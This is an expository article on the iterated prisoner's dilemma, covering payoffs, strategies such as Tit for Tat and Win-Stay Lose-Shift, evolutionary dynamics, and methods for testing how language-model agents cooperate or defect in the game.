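# The iterated prisoner's dilemma as a test of cooperation in language model agents

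## The game, its four payoffs and the effect of repetition

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither acts selfishly than if both do. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier moves. Economists, biologists and political scientists use it to study how cooperation can last among purely self-interested players. Researchers now also have language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots and AI agents, play the game to see whether they cooperate, retaliate, forgive or exploit the other player.

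According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom can shorten his own sentence by confessing against the other.

### One round

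Each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. The usual payoffs, in points, are these:

| Own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker, S) |
| Defect | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects, so it is the better move either way. Both players face the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by changing their move alone. Players may defect out of greed, to gain 2 extra points against a cooperator, or out of fear, to avoid losing 1 point against a defector.

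The payoffs can take any values as long as T > R > P > S. The dilemma requires all three inequalities. Without T > R, a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, so two cooperating players have no reason to stop. Without R > P, mutual defection is no worse than mutual cooperation, so there is no dilemma. Without P > S, defecting against a defector is no better than cooperating, so defection is no longer always the better move.

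The repeated game usually has a second condition, 2R > T + S. The standard payoffs satisfy it narrowly, 6 to 5. If T were 7, two players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 points a round, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. An experimenter could then no longer assume that a defection was a failure to cooperate, because the players might be taking turns for their mutual benefit.

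### Strategies for repeated play

When the game is repeated, a player needs a rule for responding to earlier rounds. Most of the well-known rules are memory-1 strategies, which depend only on the outcome of the previous round. With the player's own move first, the four possible outcomes are CC (both cooperated), CD (the player was exploited), DC (the player exploited the other) and DD (both defected). The table lists the memory-1 strategies that recur in the research. All of them except Always Defect cooperate in the first round.

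| Strategy | Rule | CC | CD | DC | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperate whatever happens | C | C | C | C |
| Always Defect | Defect whatever happens | D | D | D | D |
| Tit for Tat | Copy the other player's last move | C | D | C | D |
| Generous Tit for Tat | As Tit for Tat, but sometimes forgive a defection | C | D or C | C | D or C |
| Grim | Cooperate until the first defection, then defect for good | C | D | D | D |
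| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Repeat the last move after 3 or 5 points, change it after 0 or 1 | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | Defect only after being exploited | C | D | C | C |

The original Grim strategy depends on the whole history of the game. The version in the table uses only the previous round, but it plays identically unless a player makes a move by mistake, because after its first defection it never reaches CC again.

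### How likely the next round must be

Suppose that after every round the game stops with probability w and continues with probability δ = 1 − w. With w = 0.1, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Whether a player does better by cooperating depends on how much future payoff it would risk by defecting.

Take an opponent who plays Grim. A player who cooperates throughout earns R in every round that takes place, and the expected total is

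R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects at once collects T, and after that can get no more than P in any round:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 1/2.

The player faces the same comparison between cooperating and defecting in every round, so whether defection is worthwhile does not depend on when it happens. If the probability of another round is below one half, even the harshest possible punishment cannot make cooperation worthwhile.

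Tit for Tat punishes more mildly and so needs more future. Its next move depends only on the opponent's last one, which leaves an opponent three patterns worth comparing: cooperate always, defect always, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Constant defection earns the same against Tit for Tat as against Grim, so its threshold is again 1/2. The alternator does something that Grim would not allow. It takes T, accepts S in the next round while Tit for Tat retaliates, and by cooperating in that round it restores the other's cooperation, ready to exploit again. Its expected total is (T + δS) / (1 − δ²), and steady cooperation matches this when

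δ ≥ (T − R) / (R − S) = (5 − 3) / (3 − 0) = 2/3.

At δ = 0.6, for example, a player facing Tit for Tat expects 7.5 points from cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from alternating. Tit for Tat would therefore not keep such a player cooperating, although Grim would. The formula also gives another reason to require 2R > T + S. If that condition fails, (T − R) / (R − S) is at least 1, so alternating against Tit for Tat earns more than cooperating at every δ below 1.

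The same two opponents limit how generous a strategy can afford to be. In a very long game, let Generous Tit for Tat forgive a defection with probability q. Always Defect then averages 1 + 4q points a round, which stays at or below 3 as long as q is no more than 1/2. The alternator earns 5 + 3q over two rounds, which stays at or below 6 only if q is no more than 1/3. One third is therefore the ceiling with the standard payoffs. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the figure at 25%, but the general formula printed beside it also gives one third.)

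This shows only that cooperation can hold, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects from 15 papers to examine what people do in practice. By their seventh repeated game, subjects cooperated in the opening round 14% of the time when δ was too low for Grim to support cooperation. When δ was high enough, they cooperated more often, but still only 49% of the time.

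Part of the reason is fear of cooperating alone. The payoff for doing so, S, does not appear in the Grim threshold, yet Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people cooperate less when they lose more by cooperating alone. A stricter test that includes S is whether Grim is still the better choice against a player who is equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect. With the standard payoffs, this requires δ of at least 0.6. In the first round of the seventh game, cooperation was 16% where the stricter test failed and 56% where it was met. Cooperation became very common only in games that met the test by a wide margin. Three strategies, Always Defect, Grim and Tit for Tat, accounted for most of what the subjects did. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, a favourite of theorists, was never common.

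### When the last round is known

The thresholds apply when neither player knows which round will be the last. If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, the tenth is in effect a single-round game, so defection is the better move. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in the ninth round can affect the tenth, and they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so both players defect in every round.

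The argument for defecting is more secure in the last round than in earlier ones. Defecting in the tenth round is best whatever a player believes about the other, but defecting in the first requires confidence that the other player will reason through all ten rounds, expects the same in return, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts critics' objection that the argument has players expecting defection even from someone who has cooperated in every round so far. If a player thinks there is some chance that the other is playing Tit for Tat, it can be rational for both to cooperate until near the end.

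Human play falls between the two. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran a new one. People learned to cooperate conditionally up to some round and defect from then on. With experience they began defecting earlier, moving slowly towards what backward induction predicts. In simulations based on how the subjects learned, some cooperation survived long experience where the payoffs favoured it. An agent that cooperates in the first nine rounds of ten therefore behaves much as people do. An agent that cooperates in the known last round gives up points for no gain, unless it values something besides its own score.

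### Axelrod's tournaments

Much of the game's fame comes from two computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the first, in which mostly game theorists submitted 14 programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation would have earned. Tit for Tat cannot outscore an opponent in a match, because it defects only in response to a defection. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs and whose entrants had seen the first results but did not know how long the matches would last. Axelrod attributed its success to being nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving and clear.

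Later work has weakened that conclusion. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the scores from the first tournament to replay it in two stages, with group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, Tit for Tat won 11% of the time and the most successful program won 30%. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code from the second tournament running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat came first in 63% of the runs, so Axelrod's result was the most likely one but far from certain.

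Tit for Tat's success depended heavily on the programs it faced. Those in the original tournament cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many of their designers had Tit for Tat in mind. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, no program from the original tournament finished higher than sixteenth, and Tit for Tat was not the best of those. Tit for Tat also does badly when there is noise, a small chance that a move comes out wrong. When two copies play each other, one accidental defection sets off alternating retaliation, and over a long game their average falls from 3 points a round to 2.25. After the same mistake, two players using Win-Stay, Lose-Shift both defect for one round and then return to cooperating. The best strategy depends on the set of opponents, so a model that tops one tournament may not do as well in another. A strategy that does well against a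 fixed field also may not spread through a population in which players copy whoever succeeds.

### The game as a test of agents

The game is useful for testing an agent because a choice between two moves can reveal a lot once the previous round is known. Defecting after CC looks like greed, because the other player did nothing to provoke it. Defecting after CD is retaliation, and cooperating there is forgiveness. After DC, the agent can keep exploiting the other player or make amends, and after DD it can offer peace or keep defecting. Watching two agents play may show none of this, because if both cooperate from the start, six of the seven strategies in the table above produce the same record. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, therefore asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome. Later sections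 discuss the labels experimenters give to such situations.

The game is also useful because agents' answers can be compared with exact predictions. A higher stopping probability should make an agent less willing to cooperate, and with the standard payoffs, an agent that cares only about its points should not cooperate at all when the stopping probability is above one half. Pal and colleagues varied the stopping probability and the payoffs because theory and human experiments both indicate which way behaviour should change.

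The game's simplicity also limits what a result can mean. With only two players, retaliation always lands on the one who defected. In a team of five agents, withholding cooperation from a shared task also hurts the three who did nothing wrong. Players in the standard game can only cooperate or defect, so they can't help partially, talk or leave. The lack of a way to leave is a serious omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player may opt out for a payoff between P and R. In that version, defection is no longer always the best move, and mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium. An agent that retaliates in the standard game might have opted out instead if it could.

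Finally, the experimenter tells the players the payoffs. An agent negotiating a contract or sharing computing time has to estimate what each outcome is worth to both sides, and it may misjudge whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma at all. Even when players know the payoffs, how often they cooperate depends on the particular numbers. In a classic set of human experiments that Rapoport and colleagues cite, cooperation ranged from 26.8% to 77.4% across seven payoff tables, all of them prisoner's dilemmas. A cooperation rate measured with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 therefore can't be generalized to other payoffs without testing them.

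## How selection acts on strategies in a population

Evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become common when many players meet repeatedly and strategies with higher payoffs spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the idea into biology in the 1970s. The players in these models don't reason about the game or work out the best reply to an opponent's strategy. Each plays its strategy, and its payoff affects how many players will have that strategy later.

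Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two ways selection can act on strategies, and the same mathematics covers both. In the genetic version, individuals with higher payoffs have more offspring, who inherit their strategies. In the cultural version, individuals imitate others who are doing better.

### The replicator equation

The simplest model assumes a population so large that luck averages out, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of players with a certain strategy, π their average payoff, and π̄ the average payoff in the whole population. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share changes:

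dx/dt = x(π − π̄).

A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. A strategy that nobody plays stays at zero, however much it would earn.

Take a population of Tit for Tat and Always Defect players, with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a stopping probability of 0.1, so that each game lasts ten rounds on average. The expected totals are:

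| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat earns | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect earns | 14 | 10 |

Two Tit for Tat players each get 3 points per round over ten rounds. When Tit for Tat meets a defector, it gets 0 points in the first round and the defector gets 5. Both then get 1 point in each of the other nine rounds.

If Tit for Tat has a share x, its players average 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x points, and the defectors average 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. Tit for Tat earns more when 17x > 1, so it spreads once it exceeds 1/17 of the population, about 6%. For this pair the replicator equation becomes

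dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1).

The threshold is low because, against a defector, Tit for Tat earns only 1 point less than another defector would, while against a Tit for Tat player it earns 16 points more. One Tit for Tat partner therefore makes up for sixteen defectors. With n expected rounds the threshold is 1/(2n − 3), so it rises as games get shorter, to a seventh of the population for five rounds and a third for three. At two expected rounds it reaches 1, and Tit for Tat can't spread from any share. Two expected rounds correspond to a continuation probability of one half, below which cooperation isn't worthwhile even against Grim.

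The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the model in which a strategy's share of the population in each generation equals its previous share times the ratio of its payoff to the population average. Tit for Tat dies out if it starts at 5%. If it starts at 10%, it rises to only 10.6% in the next generation, but it passes 50% in the thirteenth and 90% in the sixteenth.

The model therefore predicts that the population will end up either all Tit for Tat or all Always Defect, depending on the starting mix. A few Tit for Tat players can still spread in a population of defectors if they mostly meet each other, because their payoff depends on whom they meet. In the single-round game, by contrast, defectors earn more than cooperators whatever the proportion of each, so cooperators always die out.

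### Evolutionary stability, and how defectors get back in

A population's strategy is evolutionarily stable if it drives out any sufficiently small group of players with some other strategy. Write V(A, B) for what strategy A earns against strategy B. Maynard Smith's condition is that, for every alternative B, one of these holds:

- V(A, A) > V(B, A), so the invader does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
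- V(A, A) = V(B, A) and V(A, B) > V(B, B), so the invader ties against the residents, but they do better against it than it does against itself.

In the example, Tit for Tat passes this test against Always Defect, by 30 to 14. Always Defect also passes it against Tit for Tat, by 10 to 9. Tit for Tat fails against Always Cooperate, however, because players using either strategy always cooperate with each other and score 30 points each. Selection therefore favors neither strategy, and the share of Always Cooperate players can drift up or down by chance.

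Suppose the share of unconditional cooperators drifts up to y, and then a few defectors appear. Everyone else still earns about 30. A defector earns 14 from each Tit for Tat player and 50 from each unconditional cooperator, an average of 14 + 36y, which exceeds 30 once y is above 4/9. Before the defectors appear, everyone cooperates in every round whatever the value of y, so an observer watching the moves could not tell whether the population is vulnerable to defectors.

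No strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is evolutionarily stable, because for any strategy there is another that behaves identically in every situation that arises between them. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) show that every Nash equilibrium is also open to indirect invasion, in which a harmless newcomer of this kind lets in a strategy that could not have entered alone. They expect populations to keep cycling between cooperation and defection, and their simulations show this pattern. More sophisticated players would not prevent the cycles. The level of cooperation over time depends more on which new strategies appear and how often.

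Some strategies are still harder to dislodge than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak that no population can resist every invading group as large as itself. When the game is likely to go on for long, populations using strategies that are never the first to defect and always retaliate at once can resist groups almost as large as themselves. This gives some mathematical support to Axelrod's advice to be nice and retaliatory, but only if players make no mistakes.

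The result also depends on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, simulated 20 players who could use Always Cooperate, Always Defect or Tit for Tat. The population cooperated much of the time, until drift allowed defectors to invade. Two of those three strategies are cooperative, so the set favours cooperation even before selection acts. When García and Traulsen added all the other strategies that respond only to the opponent's last move, cooperation fell modestly but noticeably. A test of language models can have the same bias if the experimenter supplies a short list of mostly cooperative strategies.

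### The Moran process and its neutral baseline

In a small population, a good strategy can die out through bad luck. A common way to model this is the Moran process, which comes from population genetics. In each step, every player plays every other. The process then selects one player to copy, at random but weighted by payoff, and one to remove, with equal probability for all. The copy replaces the removed player, so the population stays the same size and at most one player's strategy changes per step.

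In an example population of twelve, four players use Tit for Tat and eight use Always Defect. Using the totals from the table above, each Tit for Tat player meets three of its own kind and eight defectors and earns 3 × 30 + 8 × 9 = 162 points. Each defector earns 4 × 14 + 7 × 10 = 126. Tit for Tat players make up 33% of the population but earn 39% of all the points, so the first draw in a step picks one of them 39% of the time. For their number to grow, the second draw must also remove a defector, and the chance of both is 0.39 × 8/12, or 26%. The chance that their number falls is 0.61 × 4/12, or 20%. In the remaining 54% of steps, it stays the same.

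If the steps continue, one strategy eventually holds all twelve places. This is called fixation, and it is permanent unless new strategies appear from outside. The probability that a strategy reaches fixation is a natural measure of its success, but it should be compared with the neutral probability, which is the probability of fixation if payoffs made no difference. In that case, everyone in the final population would descend from one of the original twelve players, and each of the twelve would be equally likely to be that ancestor. A strategy that began with four of the twelve places would therefore take over with probability 4/12, or 1/3. In general, the neutral probability equals the strategy's initial share.

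With the payoffs included, Traulsen and Hauert's formula gives the four Tit for Tat players a 67% chance of taking over, twice the neutral figure. A single Tit for Tat player among eleven defectors takes over 16% of the time, compared with a neutral 8%, even though it initially earns less than the defectors because it has nobody to cooperate with. If chance gives it one copy, the two of them earn slightly more than the defectors, and selection favors them from then on. A single defector among eleven Tit for Tat players takes over only 0.3% of the time.

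A result from such a simulation means little without the starting numbers. If aggressive strategies take over in 60% of runs, they have done much better than chance if they started with four of the twelve places, but slightly worse than chance if they started with eight. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), who uses populations of strategies written by language models, therefore reports each result alongside the rate expected without selection.

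### Imitation and the strength of selection

In another common model, players copy each other in pairs. One player compares its payoff with that of another, drawn at random, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own))).

This is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in physics. The number β is the strength of selection. At β = 0, the player ignores payoffs and switches half the time. As β grows, the player almost always copies anyone who earns more and almost never copies anyone who earns less. At values in between, players sometimes adopt a worse strategy by mistake.

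In the population of twelve, Tit for Tat players average 1.47 points a round and defectors 1.15. A defector comparing itself with a Tit for Tat player has a 58% chance of switching if β is 1 and a 96% chance if β is 10. If the modeller uses total points per game instead of points per round, the difference in payoff is ten times as large, and the chance is 96% even when β is 1. Readers can therefore interpret a value of β only if the modeller also reports the units of payoff.

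The strength of selection can decide the result. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, derived the fixation probability for this rule at any selection strength β. One of their examples is a single-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 among 20 players, whose payoffs are summed over all their meetings. If half the players start as cooperators, their formula gives cooperation a 50% chance of taking over when β is 0, 11% when β is 0.01, and less than one in a billion when β is 0.1. A simulation with very weak selection can make a losing strategy look viable because payoffs have little effect on which strategy spreads.

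For the same reason, multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes how the population evolves under the Fermi rule unless the modeller also divides β by ten. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that under the replicator equation, the population follows the same path at a different speed.

### Recovering from mistakes

So far, the players have always made the moves they intended. With noise, two cooperative players also have to restore cooperation after an accidental defection. The table shows how two copies of each strategy play after one defects by mistake, with that player's move listed first.

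| Strategy of both players | Mistake | Next round | Round after | And then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | DC | CD | DC | keeps alternating |
| Forgiver | DC | CD | DC | keeps alternating |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | DC | DD | CC | keeps cooperating |
| Grim (memory-1) | DC | DD | DD | keeps defecting |

While the two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting, each averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 points a round. Only another mistake can end this pattern, and it is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to mutual cooperation. With repeated mistakes, the pair spends equal time in all four combinations of moves, so each player's long-run average is only 2.25 points a round.

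Forgiver falls into the same alternation because it retaliates after being exploited. It does better than Tit for Tat in the long run, since a second mistake always returns the pair to cooperation. When mistakes are rare, two Forgivers spend about half their time cooperating and half alternating, for an average payoff of 2.75 per round.

If both players use Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and one defects by mistake, that player gets 5 points and defects again, while the other gets 0 and switches to defection. Both then get 1 point, so both switch back to cooperation.

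If Generous Tit for Tat forgives a third of defections, the highest rate it can sustain with the standard payoffs, two copies go through an average of two more one-sided rounds after a mistake before one of them forgives. The pair loses 3 points in total, compared with 5 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated competition among noisy strategies that responded only to the opponent's last move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Most runs ended in universal defection. But when the initial population included a strategy very close to Tit for Tat, that strategy survived as a small minority and then drove out the defectors. A strategy close to Generous Tit for Tat then replaced it and remained.

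A year later, Nowak and Sigmund let strategies also respond to their own last move, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift did best. After ten million generations, 90% of runs had reached steady cooperation, and strategies close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift dominated about 92% of those. One reason is that a Win-Stay, Lose-Shift player that accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gets 5 points and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less than Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players, so they can't spread by chance and let defectors invade, as they can in a population playing Tit for Tat.

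Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has a weakness too, since Always Defect can invade it under the standard payoffs. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates with a defector every other round, so the defector collects 5 and 1 in turn and averages 3, the same as two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players get from cooperating. Defectors therefore do as well against the residents as the residents do, and better against other defectors. In long games, the strategy is safe from defectors only if R is greater than the average of T and P, and with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 the two are equal. Changing the strategy to cooperate only nine times out of ten after mutual defection is enough to fix this, because it holds the defector to about 2.9 points per round.

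The success of Win-Stay, Lose-Shift also depends on noise. In simulations by Bruce Linster, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, players followed fixed rules without mistakes, and Grim generally made up more than half the population. Grim performs badly in a noisy game because two Grim players never recover from an error. Researchers who run a noiseless game can therefore misjudge which strategies would last when messages go missing or agents misread each other.

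Language models can also fail to return to cooperation after a defection. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B play 30 rounds with a 10% chance that each move would flip. In one game without messages, two agents began retaliating out of step after one defected to probe the other, and by round 20 they had settled into permanent mutual defection. Across all games without messages, agents told only to maximise their own payoff returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time, whereas Win-Stay, Lose-Shift would have tried to cooperate every time. Letting the agents exchange messages raised their rate to 22%.

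### Extortion strategies

Some strategies are designed to earn more than the opponent while still making it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can force a fixed relation between the two scores, whatever the other player does. One such strategy for the standard payoffs cooperates with probability 7/8 after CC, 7/16 after CD, 3/8 after DC and 0 after DD. In a long game, a player using it always gains twice as much above 1 point a round as the opponent does. The opponent maximises its own score by always cooperating, which gives it 2.25 points a round and the player using the strategy 3.5.

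Extortion works less well in a population, because an extortioner that succeeds soon meets others like itself. Each then demands twice the other's gain, which both can get only if neither gains anything, so each earns 1 point a round. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated evolution among all memory-1 strategies and found that selection favoured extortion only in populations of roughly ten or fewer. In a group that small, a player can get ahead by lowering the others' scores as well as by raising its own. In larger populations, strategies resembling Win-Stay, Lose-Shift took over. Extortioners did help cooperation to start, as Tit for Tat does. In a very long game they earn as much as the defectors around them, so they can spread by chance and replace the defectors, and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift then replaces them.

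The result changes when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners no longer meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the faster-evolving microbes that live inside them. The hosts evolved to use extortion, and in one simulation they took more than 90% of the gains. Evolving more slowly helped the hosts because the microbes adapted to them by cooperating. A language model that stays fixed for months while its partners learn how to deal with it is in some ways like the host, so a test against copies of itself could miss the setting where extortion works best.

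### What this offers a test of language models

Experimenters need a baseline to judge whether a cooperation rate of 70% is high or low, and the theory provides one. For given payoffs, game length and noise, they can work out which strategies would spread and compare a model's play with them. For example, a model that plays strict Tit for Tat in a noisy game is using a strategy that more forgiving ones would replace.

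Researchers can also estimate whether a disposition would survive competition. Tirapongprasert and colleagues gave their agents neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions, measured what each type earned against each of the others, and put the averages into the replicator equation. They repeated the calculation on 2,000 resampled versions of the data to see how much the results depended on chance. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the versions and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, the deceptive agents died out, and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70%. The margins were small. With messages, benevolent agents earned 2.34 points a round against neutral agents, while neutral agents earned 2.33 against each other. With only 15 games for each pairing, the finding that deceptive agents lose is more secure than the ranking of the other two.

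A calculation like this shows what would happen if agents multiplied according to their payoffs. In practice, companies decide which models to release, and customers choose among them for price, speed and quality of work, not for their scores in a prisoner's dilemma. The calculation can predict something about deployed agents only if a real process acts like selection. The most plausible one is that people who use agents to buy, sell or negotiate may switch agents if they can see that some earn more than others.

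Such switching would favour strategies that earn money for the user, whether or not they are good for the agents on the other side. Selection would probably also be weak, in the Fermi rule's sense, because users see only a few noisy results and care about other things too. When a provider updates its model, every agent running on it may change strategy at once, including those that were earning the most, whereas in the Moran process agents change one at a time.

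## Labelled situations: CC temptation, DD trapped and the others

To compare a model with the strategies in the previous sections, an experimenter needs to know how it moves after each of the four outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD. Some of these may never come up in a real game, so experimenters can write the earlier rounds themselves, called a constructed history, show them to the model as if they had happened, and ask for its next move.

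### How the test works

Pal and colleagues use one of the plainest prompts. They tell the model that it is interacting with another agent over several rounds and that its reward is its total points. They then give the payoffs for two options, L and R, report what each side chose and earned in the previous round, and ask for a single letter without explanation. L is the cooperative option, but the word "cooperate" and the name of the game never appear in the prompt. To change the state, they change only the two reported moves and the corresponding points. They ask each model 50 times in each state and 50 times about the opening round, for a total of 250 answers per model.

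Experimenters repeat the question because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. If all 50 answers agree, they can be 95% confident that the model gives the other answer less than 6% of the time. With only ten identical answers, that limit rises to 26%. Repetition doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way if the prompt were worded differently.

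With an open model, experimenters can also read the probability of each move directly. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports these probabilities for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, on 100 prompts with constructed histories of 5 to 24 rounds. Defection was the likelier move on every prompt, but its average probability was only 61%. If experimenters recorded only the likelier move, the model would appear to defect every time, but sampling from the same probabilities would produce cooperation about four times in ten.

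A scenario label is a short name for a state and the incentive it creates, such as "CC temptation" or "DD trapped". These are descriptive names, not standard terms, so a published result should define them. With the standard payoffs, the four situations are:

| State | Points just received | Pull on the player | Cooperating looks like | Defecting looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC ("temptation") | 3 (R) | 5 points for defecting if the other cooperates again | Keeping a working arrangement | Breaking it for T |
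| CD (exploited) | 0 (S) | Getting even, or avoiding another 0 | Forgiveness | Retaliation |
| DC (exploiting) | 5 (T) | Another 5, if the other still cooperates | Making amends | Continued exploitation |
| DD ("trapped") | 1 (P) | Avoiding the 0 points for cooperating alone | Risking S to restart cooperation | Staying in the trap |

The last two columns describe only how a move looks. Whether it is a good move depends on how the other player will respond and how long the game will last.

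### What a defection after CC gains and loses

Suppose the continuation probability δ is 0.9 and the opponent plays Grim. After CC, a player who keeps cooperating expects 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 points from this round on. A player who defects gets 5 now and at most 1 in each later round, which makes 14. The difference has two parts:

gain now: T − R = 5 − 3 = 2

loss later: δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) = 0.9 × 2 / 0.1 = 18.

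Defecting therefore loses the player 16 points overall. In a known last round, defecting gains 2 points and there is no later loss. With exactly two rounds left, the player does best to cooperate and then defect, which earns 8 points, because defecting in both rounds earns only 6.

The opponent matters as much as the horizon. The table gives expected totals after CC, again with δ = 0.9. It leaves out Always Defect because CC can't occur against it without a mistake.

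| Opponent | Cooperate from now on | Defect from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 50 |
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 14 |
| Grim | 30 | 14 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | 30 | 31.1 |
| Forgiver | 30 | 31.1 |

Against Always Cooperate, a player that cares only about its own points clearly does better by defecting. Defecting is also slightly better against Win-Stay, Lose-Shift and Forgiver. A constant defector averages 3 points a round against either strategy, the same as a cooperator would, but it gets 5 points before it gets 1, which is an advantage when the game may stop. So Forgiver is no longer a Nash equilibrium once the game has any chance of ending, as Pal and colleagues note.

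Tit for Tat and Grim look equally strict in the table only because the player never stops defecting. Against Tit for Tat, a player who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points immediately and loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the next round, for a net loss of 0.7. Against Grim, the same defection loses the player at least 16 points.

A player who has seen only CC can't tell these opponents apart, because all five cooperate as long as the player does. If the opponent must be either Always Cooperate or Grim, defecting gains 20 points against the first and loses 16 against the second. Defecting therefore has the higher expected score if the probability of Always Cooperate is above 4/9. A model that defects in a "CC temptation" test may be greedy and also correct, given the probabilities it assigns to the possible opponents. The right answer depends on the horizon and the opponent as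 well as the label.

A test written as a story can easily leave out the same information. *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023) includes a template that a language model uses to write realistic prisoner's dilemmas on randomly chosen themes. If a story doesn't make clear whether the two parties will deal with each other again, nobody can tell whether defecting would be a mistake.

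People sometimes defect after CC even when they know it lowers their expected score. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, had people play 24 repeated games against a robot that they were told played Grim. Players earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting alone and 30 for mutual defection, so cooperation was the better choice whenever δ, the chance of another round, was above one half. In the first round, 9.5% of subjects cooperated when δ was 0.1, and 76% did when it was 0.7. But they cooperated less as a game went on, even though δ stayed the same. At δ = 0.7, a player who abandoned mutual cooperation gained 45 points at once and gave up an expected 105 from later rounds.

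Duffy and colleagues suggest that these subjects were "sniping", or trying to guess the last round and defect just in time. Subjects who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking sniped more. Earlier researchers had counted a defection straight after mutual cooperation as a mistake in carrying out a strategy. A player might make this move out of greed, by mistake, or as a bet that the game is about to end. An experimenter could rule out the last explanation by guaranteeing, say, five more rounds.

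### When a peace offer after DD pays

After DD, suppose the other player is about to defect again. Cooperating now brings 0 points instead of 1. If the offer persuades the other player to cooperate for good from the next round, both earn 3 instead of 1 in every later round, which is worth the same 18 points as before. If it fails, the player goes back to defecting and has lost 1 point. With a probability p of success, the offer pays when 18p > 1, so p needs to be only a little over 1/18, or 5.6%. In general the condition is

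p > (P − S)(1 − δ) / (δ(R − P)).

The threshold rises quickly as games get shorter, from about 0.5% when δ is 0.99 to 21% when δ is 0.7 and 50% when δ is 0.5. Below δ = 1/3, even certain success would not make up for the lost point, and in a known last round the offer only loses a point. The threshold also depends on how long cooperation lasts. At δ = 0.9, if the other player would cooperate for only one round before both return to defection, the chance of success has to be above 56%.

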